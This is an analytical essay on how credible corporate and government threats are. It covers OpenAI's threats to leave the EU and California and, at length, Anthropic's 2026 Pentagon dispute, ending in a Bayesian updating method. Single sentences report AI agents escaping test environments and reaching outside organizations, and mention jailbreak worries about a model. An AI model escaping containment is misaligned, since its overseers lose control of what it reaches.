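European politicians objected at once. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the digital market, accused Altman of blackmail. Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the drafting in the European Parliament, defended a proposal that companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, and told Reuters he saw no reason "why any company would shy away from transparency" (ThePrint). ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* (2023) attributes the reversal to this backlash. If that is right, Altman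 withdrew the threat to stop the criticism it had caused. Kertzer and Brutger would call that criticism a belligerence cost, because it was a penalty for making the threat.

Altman's retreat seems to have done him little harm. The Next Web's opinion column *Tech lords threatening to pull services should stop crying wolf* (2023) dared him to carry out his threat, which is some evidence that people would take his next one less seriously. There was no sign that customers, staff or investors punished OpenAI, and they had little reason to, because few wanted it to leave Europe.

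OpenAI's dealings with Italy the month before were better evidence of what it would do than its threat to withdraw. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company cut off ChatGPT there. Rather than lose the market, it changed the product enough to satisfy the regulator and restored service four weeks later. Time magazine reported in June that OpenAI had also privately lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep the AI Act from treating its general-purpose systems as inherently "high-risk," a category with heavy obligations. The final law gave such systems separate rules, so nobody learned what OpenAI would have done under the draft Altman disliked.

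OpenAI stayed in the EU and signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, shortly before the EU's rules on such AI began to apply. Meta refused to sign. A year later, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matched the code (*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws 2026). On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan 2026).

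A company can also stay and fall short of what the regulator expects, which talk of leaving tends to obscure. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a recent security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), which adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing its first formal cases under the AI Act, against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments that summer and reached outside organizations (*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, Faisal 2026). The Commission had not opened the cases, and neither company had commented.

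The fines are too small to make a threat to leave believable. A company that earns 10% of its revenue in the EU would lose less by paying the maximum fine every year than by leaving. The Commission's power to restrict access worries such a company more, because a restriction would cause the same loss as leaving.

### OpenAI and California

OpenAI's next reported threat, to leave California, was never made in public. In 2025 the company wanted to restructure as a for-profit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object, partly because it had begun as a charity. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan. The Decoder explains in *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* that opposition to the restructuring put a $19 billion funding deal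 at risk. A spokesperson said OpenAI had no concrete plans to move.

A leak like this can put pressure on a government without committing the company to anything. It is also hard to interpret, because the person who talked to the newspaper may have wanted to frighten the state or embarrass OpenAI, and because companies discuss many options they never seriously consider.

Altman then did the opposite of Schelling's house buyer. He reportedly told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that he wanted OpenAI to stay, and that he would neither leave nor sue even if Bonta blocked the plan (Asianet Newsable, citing the Journal). On 27 October the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025), and Bonta's office announced the next day that it would not oppose the restructuring. OpenAI had agreed to remain in California, put safety first and use its charitable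 assets for their intended purpose, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025).

Altman's assurance removed a threat, but it also gave him something to offer, because a promise to stay is more valuable to a state after reports that the company might leave. The written agreement is a firmer commitment than his tweet about Europe, since Bonta can hold the company to a signed document.

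### The threats side by side

| Threat | How specific it was | Estimated cost of acting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, China, 2010 | Firm about ending censorship, vague about leaving | A few hundred million dollars a year | Moved search to Hong Kong and kept other business. Later built a censored search app, then dropped it |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | Exact | Small, as news was under 4% of the feed | Blocked news for about a week, until the government amended the bill |
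| Meta, Canada, 2023 | Exact | Close to nothing, against C$62 million a year for complying | Block still in place in early December 2026, with a deal rumored |
| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | Loose: only if it could not comply | No public estimate | Withdrew the remark in two days and stayed |
| OpenAI, California, 2025 | None made in public | No public estimate | Agreed to stay |

Five cases are too few to show how often companies carry out such threats. These are famous or recent ones, and a different five might look quite different. No such table would include a government that quietly dropped a bill after a private warning. Even the public cases are a skewed sample, because companies choose which threats to make.

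## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025–2026

Meta and Google threatened to stop serving countries whose laws they disliked, but in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the customer threatened to leave and take other customers with it. Outsiders can compare what the two sides said in public with how they dealt with each other in private, because Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted their emails and memos at length in her order of 27 August 2026. The selection isn't neutral, since the government compiled the official record of its decision and Anthropic added the email that embarrassed the government most.

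### A supplier with two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Nothing in the government's record shows that officials considered Anthropic a supply chain risk before March 2026.

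Anthropic's terms let the Department use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and mount cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model that the Department had installed. When Anthropic insisted on the limits, it was therefore relying on the Department to honor them in good faith. The Department fought them hard, as a customer would if it expected to honor them.

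In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering the Department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He gave up nothing by issuing the order, but it made an exception for Anthropic more awkward because other suppliers could now ask for the same one. The constraint was still weak. Hegseth could rewrite his own rule, so his negotiators couldn't convincingly claim that it stopped them from making a deal.

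### What the negotiators wrote to each other

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. Lin found these private talks "staid and respectful." Amodei's arguments were mostly practical. He wrote that existing law did not foresee what AI could do with data about Americans, that Claude might collect more than its user intended, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

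Amodei's offer to make leaving easier is some evidence that he was not bluffing, because a company that is bluffing to keep a contract wants the customer to think leaving would be painful. But if he knew how much the military had come to depend on Claude, he may have expected the Department to turn him down.

If Claude's unreliability is the only reason for the weapons limit, a better model could remove that reason, and Anthropic could then drop the limit without breaking its word. In court, the company said that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded," a reason that would still apply to a better model. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is consistent with both reasons, so it is a poor guide to what the company will do once its models are reliable enough.

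Michael remembered the talks differently. In a memo of 2 March he wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in military operations. He later told the court he meant a 4 December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no other evidence for this claim. Both sides may have been honestly describing the same offer. Anthropic could have thought it was being flexible, while an officer would have pictured waiting for a company to answer the phone during an attack.

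Michael had a second grievance. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Department before the ban that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

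By then the two sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 12 February he gave the *New York Times* an interview on the subject. Hegseth said the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Newspapers described the private talks, citing unnamed people, and Amodei and Michael complained to each other about the publicity.

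### An ultimatum with two threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, and make Anthropic provide Claude without its limits.

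Anthropic's refusal is much better evidence of resolve because it came after the first threat, on 24 February. The July agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic later estimated that losing all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," at least twenty times as much. A company that cared only moderately about the limits might have given up the agreement and hoped that grateful customers would make up the difference, but it could hardly have expected them to replace billions.

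Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably have told Amodei to take the threat less seriously. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. If Amodei expected a judge to block the harshest penalties, he was risking less than the full punishment.

Compulsion under the Defense Production Act would have affected Anthropic differently. It would have removed the limits without the company's consent, so Amodei could have told his staff he had no choice. A chief executive who mainly feared his own employees could have accepted that, but one who cared about how Claude was used might have dreaded it more than losing money. Hegseth threatened compulsion but never carried it out, so how Amodei would have responded is unknown.

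Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. A defender of Hegseth can answer that a supplier you can't control is dangerous because you can't do without it. That explains why the Department would want a replacement, but not why it would force a company to keep supplying models that it suspected the company of planning to sabotage.

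Amodei published his refusal on 26 February, a day before the deadline. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He could have said this by email, as he had for three months. Publishing the refusal tied his hands, because his staff and customers now knew what he had promised not to do. It also made quietly extending the deadline harder for Hegseth, which is the drawback of public threats in Kurizaki's model.

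The public statement also left Anthropic in a better position to sue than a private email would have, whether or not Amodei planned it. The government punished Anthropic the next day, and Lin treated the timing as evidence of retaliation for speech.

### The decision that Hegseth called final

According to the times in Lin's order, Trump posted at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Department six months to phase it out, and said the government would "not do business with them again!" A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation, banned military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic," and called the decision "final."

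Both posts took little effort to write, but together they made it harder for the government to back down. On the government's side, the president's approval matters most. After he had spoken, no official could sign a new contract with Anthropic without making his words look empty. The abuse in the posts, such as "Leftwing nut jobs" and the remarks about Silicon Valley ideology, was presumably meant for political supporters. The ban on contractors was also aimed at the other companies that sell to the military.

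Agencies complied quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude the same day, and the federal personnel agency blocked it. The director of the housing finance regulator announced that his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Treasury followed on Monday. Few of these agencies were involved in military operations, so fear of wartime sabotage doesn't explain their bans well.

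### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon said that it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Lin describes the contract only through an internal memo that Amodei sent his employees on 27 February, in which he called the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Department "safety theater." Amodei had a strong incentive to see the deal that way, since the Pentagon had just dropped his company. He apologized after the memo leaked.

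The memo was also a message to the staff who would have to accept any deal. Amodei told them that the government disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported regulating AI, and had held to its red lines. After writing that, he would have found it harder to bring them a contract that dropped those red lines.

If the Department did accept a safety layer from OpenAI, its objection was narrower than Hegseth's language implied. It may have been willing to let a supplier build safeguards into a model, as long as the contract gave the supplier no say over how the military used it. That distinction matters to a military lawyer, and it would make the dispute less about safety than about who controls the military's use of AI.

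Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic. A lab that replaces it may therefore have to satisfy staff who share some of Anthropic's objections.

### The label and the "very close" email

On Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post, Michael wrote the four-page memo that became the government's whole written case. Department rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was also the negotiator, said reorganizations had moved the job to his office. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day.

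Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" with Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat. He gave four reasons: the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, exploited the Department's good-faith talks "for Anthropic's own public relations," and questioned a military use of Claude during active operations.

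The publicity charge has some basis, since Anthropic took the argument to the public more than once during the talks. But so did Hegseth, and the newspapers' unnamed sources could have come from either side. Lin quotes nothing from the emails to suggest that Amodei was prolonging the talks to stay in the news. Michael also wrote the memo to support a decision that Hegseth had already announced, so it is weak evidence of what had worried him in January. Anthropic's publicity doesn't settle its motive, because a company that wanted attention and a sincere one that wanted protection from a more powerful opponent would both have gone public.

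On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day.

Lin found the email hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a hostile company. An innocent explanation is that signing the disputed term would have removed the risk, but the government's own lawyers told Lin that the Department feared Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract said. If that was the fear, no contract wording could have brought the sides close to agreement.

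Michael may have used the label as leverage, since a company whose customers are panicking has more reason to sign. Or he may have wanted a deal that his superiors did not. In that case his offer was worth little, because Hegseth and Trump would both have had to reverse themselves within a week for the deal to go through.

The deal didn't happen. The news site The Information published Amodei's memo to his staff in an article dated 4 March, and Michael soon said publicly that there was no active negotiation. The leak may have ended the talks by making it embarrassing for officials to sign with a man who had accused them of lying. The timing is consistent with that, but a refusal from Hegseth or Trump would also have ended the talks.

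### The Mythos talks

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the designation and the contractor ban, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order while the case continued. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new model, Mythos, for defending computer systems against attack. It had briefed senior officials before the announcement. It later gave government partners access and covered part of the cost of the work on critical software.

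On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, seven weeks after Trump said the government would never deal with Anthropic again. News reports from the same period said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were already deploying it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which was still excluding Claude at the time under a second law that Lin's injunction didn't cover.

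Trump's vow was explicit and public, so breaking it should have carried a penalty, but there was no obvious one. The people who liked his attack on Anthropic had little reason to follow federal software purchases, and Lin's injunction gave officials an excuse to reverse course. Mythos had also changed what the government lost by refusing to deal with Anthropic. The retreat is good evidence that "will not do business with them again" was weaker than it sounded, and modest evidence that nobody in the White House thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

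Anthropic's generosity can also be read in more than one way. The company may have believed that a model good at finding security flaws should help defend the country. It also gained a useful argument, because its lawyers could ask why the government was working with a company it called a threat. Lin asked the same question in her ruling.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress had given each its own route to judicial review. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* partly attributes the courts' different early rulings to this.

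| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a system |
| Court | Judge Lin in California | D.C. Circuit |
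| Result | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled on Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, as well as the supply chain risk label. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it, and had misapplied § 3252. She noted that the idea of a supply chain risk first appears in the record after the dispute became public, although Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years. In his memo, Michael cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust.

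The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the government's lawyers had said they would still have been concerned if Anthropic had accepted the contract. She also found that the government's technical case had collapsed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

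The D.C. Circuit majority started from the wider wording of the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a system without bad intentions, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." When Anthropic said it had no kill switch, Katsas answered that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Department would need new versions. He also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one case, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

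On free speech, the majority saw the government's action only as a response to the refused contract term. It left Hegseth to choose between "a clean break" and a slow review of each use of Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case against Lin's decision, arguing that a supplier who keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders cannot accept.

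Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, which do not include a contractor openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

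The rulings can both be correct because they interpret different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They conflict on why the Department acted, perhaps partly because the courts were judging different actions. Lin was reviewing a set of punishments that reached housing regulators and private business deals, which a contract term does not explain well. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the exclusion of one product from one department's systems, for which a contract term is a plausible reason. Lin's case is therefore more informative about whether officials were angry about the publicity, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling deserves serious weight on whether the Department also had a genuine procurement problem.

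The judges' political backgrounds also deserve some weight, because people learn less from a ruling they could have predicted by knowing who appointed the judge. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. In California, the government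 had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency suspension, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. The government's patience might suggest that it saw no emergency, but it also had less need to hurry because the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in place.

### What the stand cost and earned

Anthropic supplied most of the loss figures in lawsuits where larger losses helped its case. It estimated that the full set of punishments would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Department. More than 100 business customers wrote to ask about the risks of working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

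In April, the D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the exclusion, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

Anthropic avoided much of the threatened loss because Lin blocked the broadest measures 27 days after Trump's post. It is less clear what happened to the company's existing contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case says that the Department canceled them in March, but government lawyers later argued before Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. She attributed that to her injunction. The September ruling may have cost the company more business. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

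The stand also earned Anthropic goodwill, and the government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because they described a period when her injunction was protecting the company. She was right on the legal question of harm. The growth does matter for judging the stand's overall effect on Anthropic, but it may have come from better models. Lin cites evidence that customers might leave, but none that customers came because of the stand. By November investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so the dispute can't have done lasting damage on the scale Anthropic feared in March.

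These later gains are poor evidence about resolve, because on 26 February Amodei knew about the threats but could not count on the injunction, let alone the share sale.

### Sincere limits

The simplest account is that both sides meant what they said. Anthropic thought two uses of Claude were wrong or unsafe, and the Department thought no supplier should restrict lawful operations. This explains much of what happened. Anthropic's limits predated the dispute, Amodei defended them to Michael in private in much the same terms as in public, and he let a deadline pass with billions at stake. The Department had made its rule for all AI contracts before the ultimatum.

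The assumption that both sides were sincere explains the details less well. If Anthropic's limits were absolute, it's odd that its leaders discussed exceptions by telephone, though exceptions make sense if the worry was reliability. Sincerity also didn't require an essay and a newspaper interview in the middle of a negotiation. A sincere belief in "any lawful use" explains why the government ended the contract, but not why it told every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, which Hegseth didn't have the power to order.

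A lab can also be sincere about one limit and still give way on others. In the same week, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause dangerous training, so its firmness on these two uses doesn't show that it is firm in general.

### Bargaining theater

In the steel dispute of 1952, the gap between public and private positions gave the theater away. The same comparison is possible here.

| Subject | In public | In private |
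|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's concerns | Hegseth: an attempt to "seize veto power" over operations | Hegseth, three days earlier: "understandable" |
| Prospects for a deal | Hegseth: the decision is final | Michael, five days later: "very close" |
| The two limits | Amodei: will keep both | Amodei: will keep both, perhaps with exceptions |
| The Department's honesty | Amodei: no direct accusation | Amodei to his staff: "straight up lies" |

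On the point in dispute, the officials' public and private positions differed much more than Amodei's did. The theater account therefore fits the government better than it fits Anthropic, although Amodei was more polite in public than he felt.

The theater account has trouble explaining even the government's behavior. Theater is meant to produce a better deal, but Trump acted before his own side's deadline. An official who wanted a signature would normally have used the last hour to press for one. Amodei had publicly refused the day before, so Trump may have thought the hour was useless, but in that case he was carrying out a threat rather than bargaining with it. The account also doesn't explain why no agreement followed in March, when the two negotiators thought they were close, or in the months when the government was using Mythos.

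### An example for other suppliers

Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Such an example would be aimed at other companies, which would explain why officials announced the punishment on social media before anyone had done the paperwork, why it went so far beyond the Department's own contracts, and why Hegseth mentioned his many other vendors. The "very close" email would also fit, since officials could humiliate the company in public and then sign with it quietly.

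Other suppliers were affected whatever the intention. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and Henderson expected the next AI supplier to feel the same pressure.

It is harder to say what lesson the example was meant to teach. If it was that no supplier may keep limits, a quiet deal five days later would have undermined it unless Anthropic gave up its limits. Lin thought the lesson was that suppliers must not criticize the Department publicly, but that does not explain the 9 January rule, which applied to suppliers whether or not they had criticized it. The D.C. Circuit majority's account explains the rule and the exclusion, but not the insults or the boycott. Different officials may have had different lessons in mind.

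Michael seems to have attached new contract language to his email of 4 March. Lin doesn't quote it, but it could narrow this down. If that draft kept Anthropic's two limits, the government was willing to accept them in private just after punishing Anthropic in public, and the punishment was for the publicity. If the draft dropped them, Anthropic was much closer to giving way than Amodei's public statements suggest.

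## How an outside observer should update

Someone who read the news on 27 February 2026 had to judge Anthropic and the Department of War without the emails that a court later made public. Bayes' rule shows how far each new piece of evidence should move that judgment.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

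odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a company will still have its limit on military use a year from now. Firm companies will keep the limit, and bluffers will drop it under pressure. The observer starts with a 50% chance that the company is firm. The company then vows in public never to drop the limit. If 90% of firm companies and 60% of bluffers would make that vow, firm companies are 1.5 times as likely to make it. The odds that the company is firm become 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

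Next the government threatens to cut the company off, and the company accepts a large loss rather than give in. Perhaps 80% of firm companies would do that, but only 10% of bluffers. Those bluffers may hope that a court will rescue them and plan to give in if it doesn't. The company's choice multiplies the odds that it is firm by 8, to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

Silence is evidence too. If the company had made no vow, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.4, and the estimate would have fallen to 20%. Before the company acts, the observer expects a vow with 75% probability, so the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. This average always equals the starting estimate. An observer who would lower the estimate either way, treating a vow as theater and silence as weakness, has decided before seeing the evidence.

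The result depends on rates that nobody has measured, so it is worth changing them to see what happens.

| Change to the assumptions | Ratio for the vow | Ratio for the loss | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 8 | 92% |
| Bluffers vow as often as firm companies | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Bluffers accept the loss 20% of the time | 1.5 | 4 | 86% |
| Bluffers accept the loss 40% of the time | 1.5 | 2 | 75% |
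| The observer starts at 20% | 1.5 | 8 | 75% |

Treating the vow as worthless evidence lowers the observer's estimate by only three points. The estimate depends most on how often a bluffer would accept the loss. That is also the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on what the company privately expected to get back.

### When one event causes another

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the second one is calculated for companies that have already made the vow. Suppose the government cuts off every company that vows, before any of them can retract. Firm companies and bluffers suffer the same loss, so the ratio for the loss is 1 and the estimate stays at 60%. Multiplying by 8 in this case would count the vow twice.

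A bluffer that has made a vow may also accept a loss for a while, because its staff would be furious if it retreated immediately. If 30% of such bluffers did this, the ratio would be 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and the estimate would be 80%.

The same caution applies to news coverage. Five newspapers that quote one unnamed official are one piece of evidence.

### A procedure

The research on signaling suggests six steps, which work equally well for a company and a government.

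1. Write the claim as a dated prediction that a stranger could check. "Anthropic is serious" can never turn out wrong. "On 31 December 2026 Anthropic will not have agreed to either of the two uses it refuses" can. The observer should also write down a starting probability before reading further.
2. Name the audience that would punish a retreat, and ask whether it would notice one. For a company this is usually its staff, and for an appointed official it may be only the president. If nobody would notice or care, the ratio for a vow is close to 1.
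3. Price the act net of what it earns. In the earlier example of a lawsuit, the chance of a favorable ruling cut the expected loss from a rupture from 100 to 60. If the quarrel also brings in sales worth 15, the company is giving up 45.
4. Check whether the actor can reverse quietly. A company might keep its ban on "mass surveillance" and narrow its definition of the term, and a department might leave an exclusion in place and grant waivers.
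5. Look for signs of continued talks, such as new drafts, postponed dates or long transition periods. They are evidence that a position described as final may not be, but they are poor evidence of insincerity, since sincere people negotiate too.
6. Update again when private records appear. It helps to decide beforehand what a sincere actor's emails would look like, because almost any email can seem damning to a reader who already has a theory.

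### The Pentagon dispute on three dates

The prediction for the company, given in the first step, is that Anthropic won't have agreed by the end of 2026 to let the Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The prediction for the officials is equally easy to check and comes from Trump's vow never to do business with Anthropic again. It is that no federal agency will take up a new Anthropic model before the end of 2026. Both predictions start at 50%. The ratios in the two tables are illustrations, and each row uses only what was public by its date.

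| Date | Evidence about the company | Ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Essay and interview calling for limits | 1.5 | 60% |
| | Refusal after Hegseth's threats | 4 | 86% |
| | Weakened its promise to pause training, the same week | 0.8 | 83% |
| 5 March | Amodei describes "productive conversations" | 0.7 | 77% |
| | His leaked memo tells staff that the company held its red lines | 1.5 | 83% |
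| 27 August | Almost six months without conceding, mostly under a court's protection | 1.2 | 86% |
| | Private emails that match its public position | 3 | 95% |
| | Michael's "very close" email | 0.7 | 93% |

Refusing on 27 February gets a ratio of 4 rather than 8 for two reasons. Trump announced the ban 73 minutes before the deadline, so nobody saw whether Anthropic would have held out to the end. A well-advised company could also have doubted that Hegseth had the power to ban contractors from dealing with it. The ban has no row because the government imposed it and Anthropic made no further choice.

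The week's conflicting signals left the estimate for the company unchanged. Amodei's remark about the talks could have meant that he was softening. The memo suggested the opposite, but a chief executive who writes to his whole staff knows that somebody may leak the message. Michael's email was still private, so outside observers could not take it into account.

By 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had published extracts from the correspondence. The emails get only 3 because the memo had already revealed some of the same information. Michael's optimism lowers the estimate a little, since he may have been optimistic partly because Anthropic had changed its position.

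| Date | Evidence about the officials | Ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's vow never to do business with Anthropic again | 1.2 | 55% |
| | Hegseth carries out his threat to order the designation | 2 | 71% |
| | Six-month phase-out | 0.8 | 66% |
| 5 March | Formal designation | 1.2 | 70% |
| | Amodei describes continuing talks | 0.5 | 54% |
| | Michael denies that any are active | 1.25 | 59% |
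| 27 August | Agencies reported to be using Anthropic's new model, Mythos | 0.02 | 3% |

The agencies that dropped Claude after Trump's post were obeying him, so their bans add nothing to the estimate of his resolve.

Unlike the other rows, the last row nearly settles the question. In June, after the April reports that agencies were deploying Mythos, the government acted against the company again by imposing export controls on a later version, Mythos 5. Amazon and other companies had warned that users could "jailbreak" it, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials lifted that block two weeks later and let Anthropic release the model to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The remaining 3% allows for mistaken reports or trials too small to count.

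An observer who gave the ban a 66% chance of lasting would have leaned the wrong way. The Department's demand for all lawful uses needs a separate prediction, because officials can be firm about a contract term while being careless about a boycott. That demand fared better than the ban. By 27 August there was no public sign that the Department had signed a contract containing Anthropic's two limits.

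A reader who thinks the courts made Anthropic's refusal fairly safe might use a ratio of 2 where the table has 4. The estimate for the company would then be 71% on 27 February and 86% on 27 August, so the disagreement with the table shrinks as evidence accumulates but doesn't disappear.

### What a leaked bill adds

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been circulating the draft in Congress. The company had also published its policy views, so outsiders could compare what it asked for in public and in private.

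Observers first had to establish whose draft bill it was. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, points out that its 37 pages never mention Anthropic. The draft was last edited on 29 September, its findings section was empty, and some penalties were blank. The link to the company rested on Politico's reporting until Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed it.

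The natural comparison is with the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

| Subject | Public framework, June | Private draft, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from developers with large revenue or research budgets | The same computing threshold, with a revenue test |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then narrowly | Overrides state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
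| Outside evaluators | Published standards, possible licensing, and protection against labs choosing lenient evaluators | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | A menu of options, from agency orders to lawsuits only | Commerce must persuade a federal court that mass harm is imminent |

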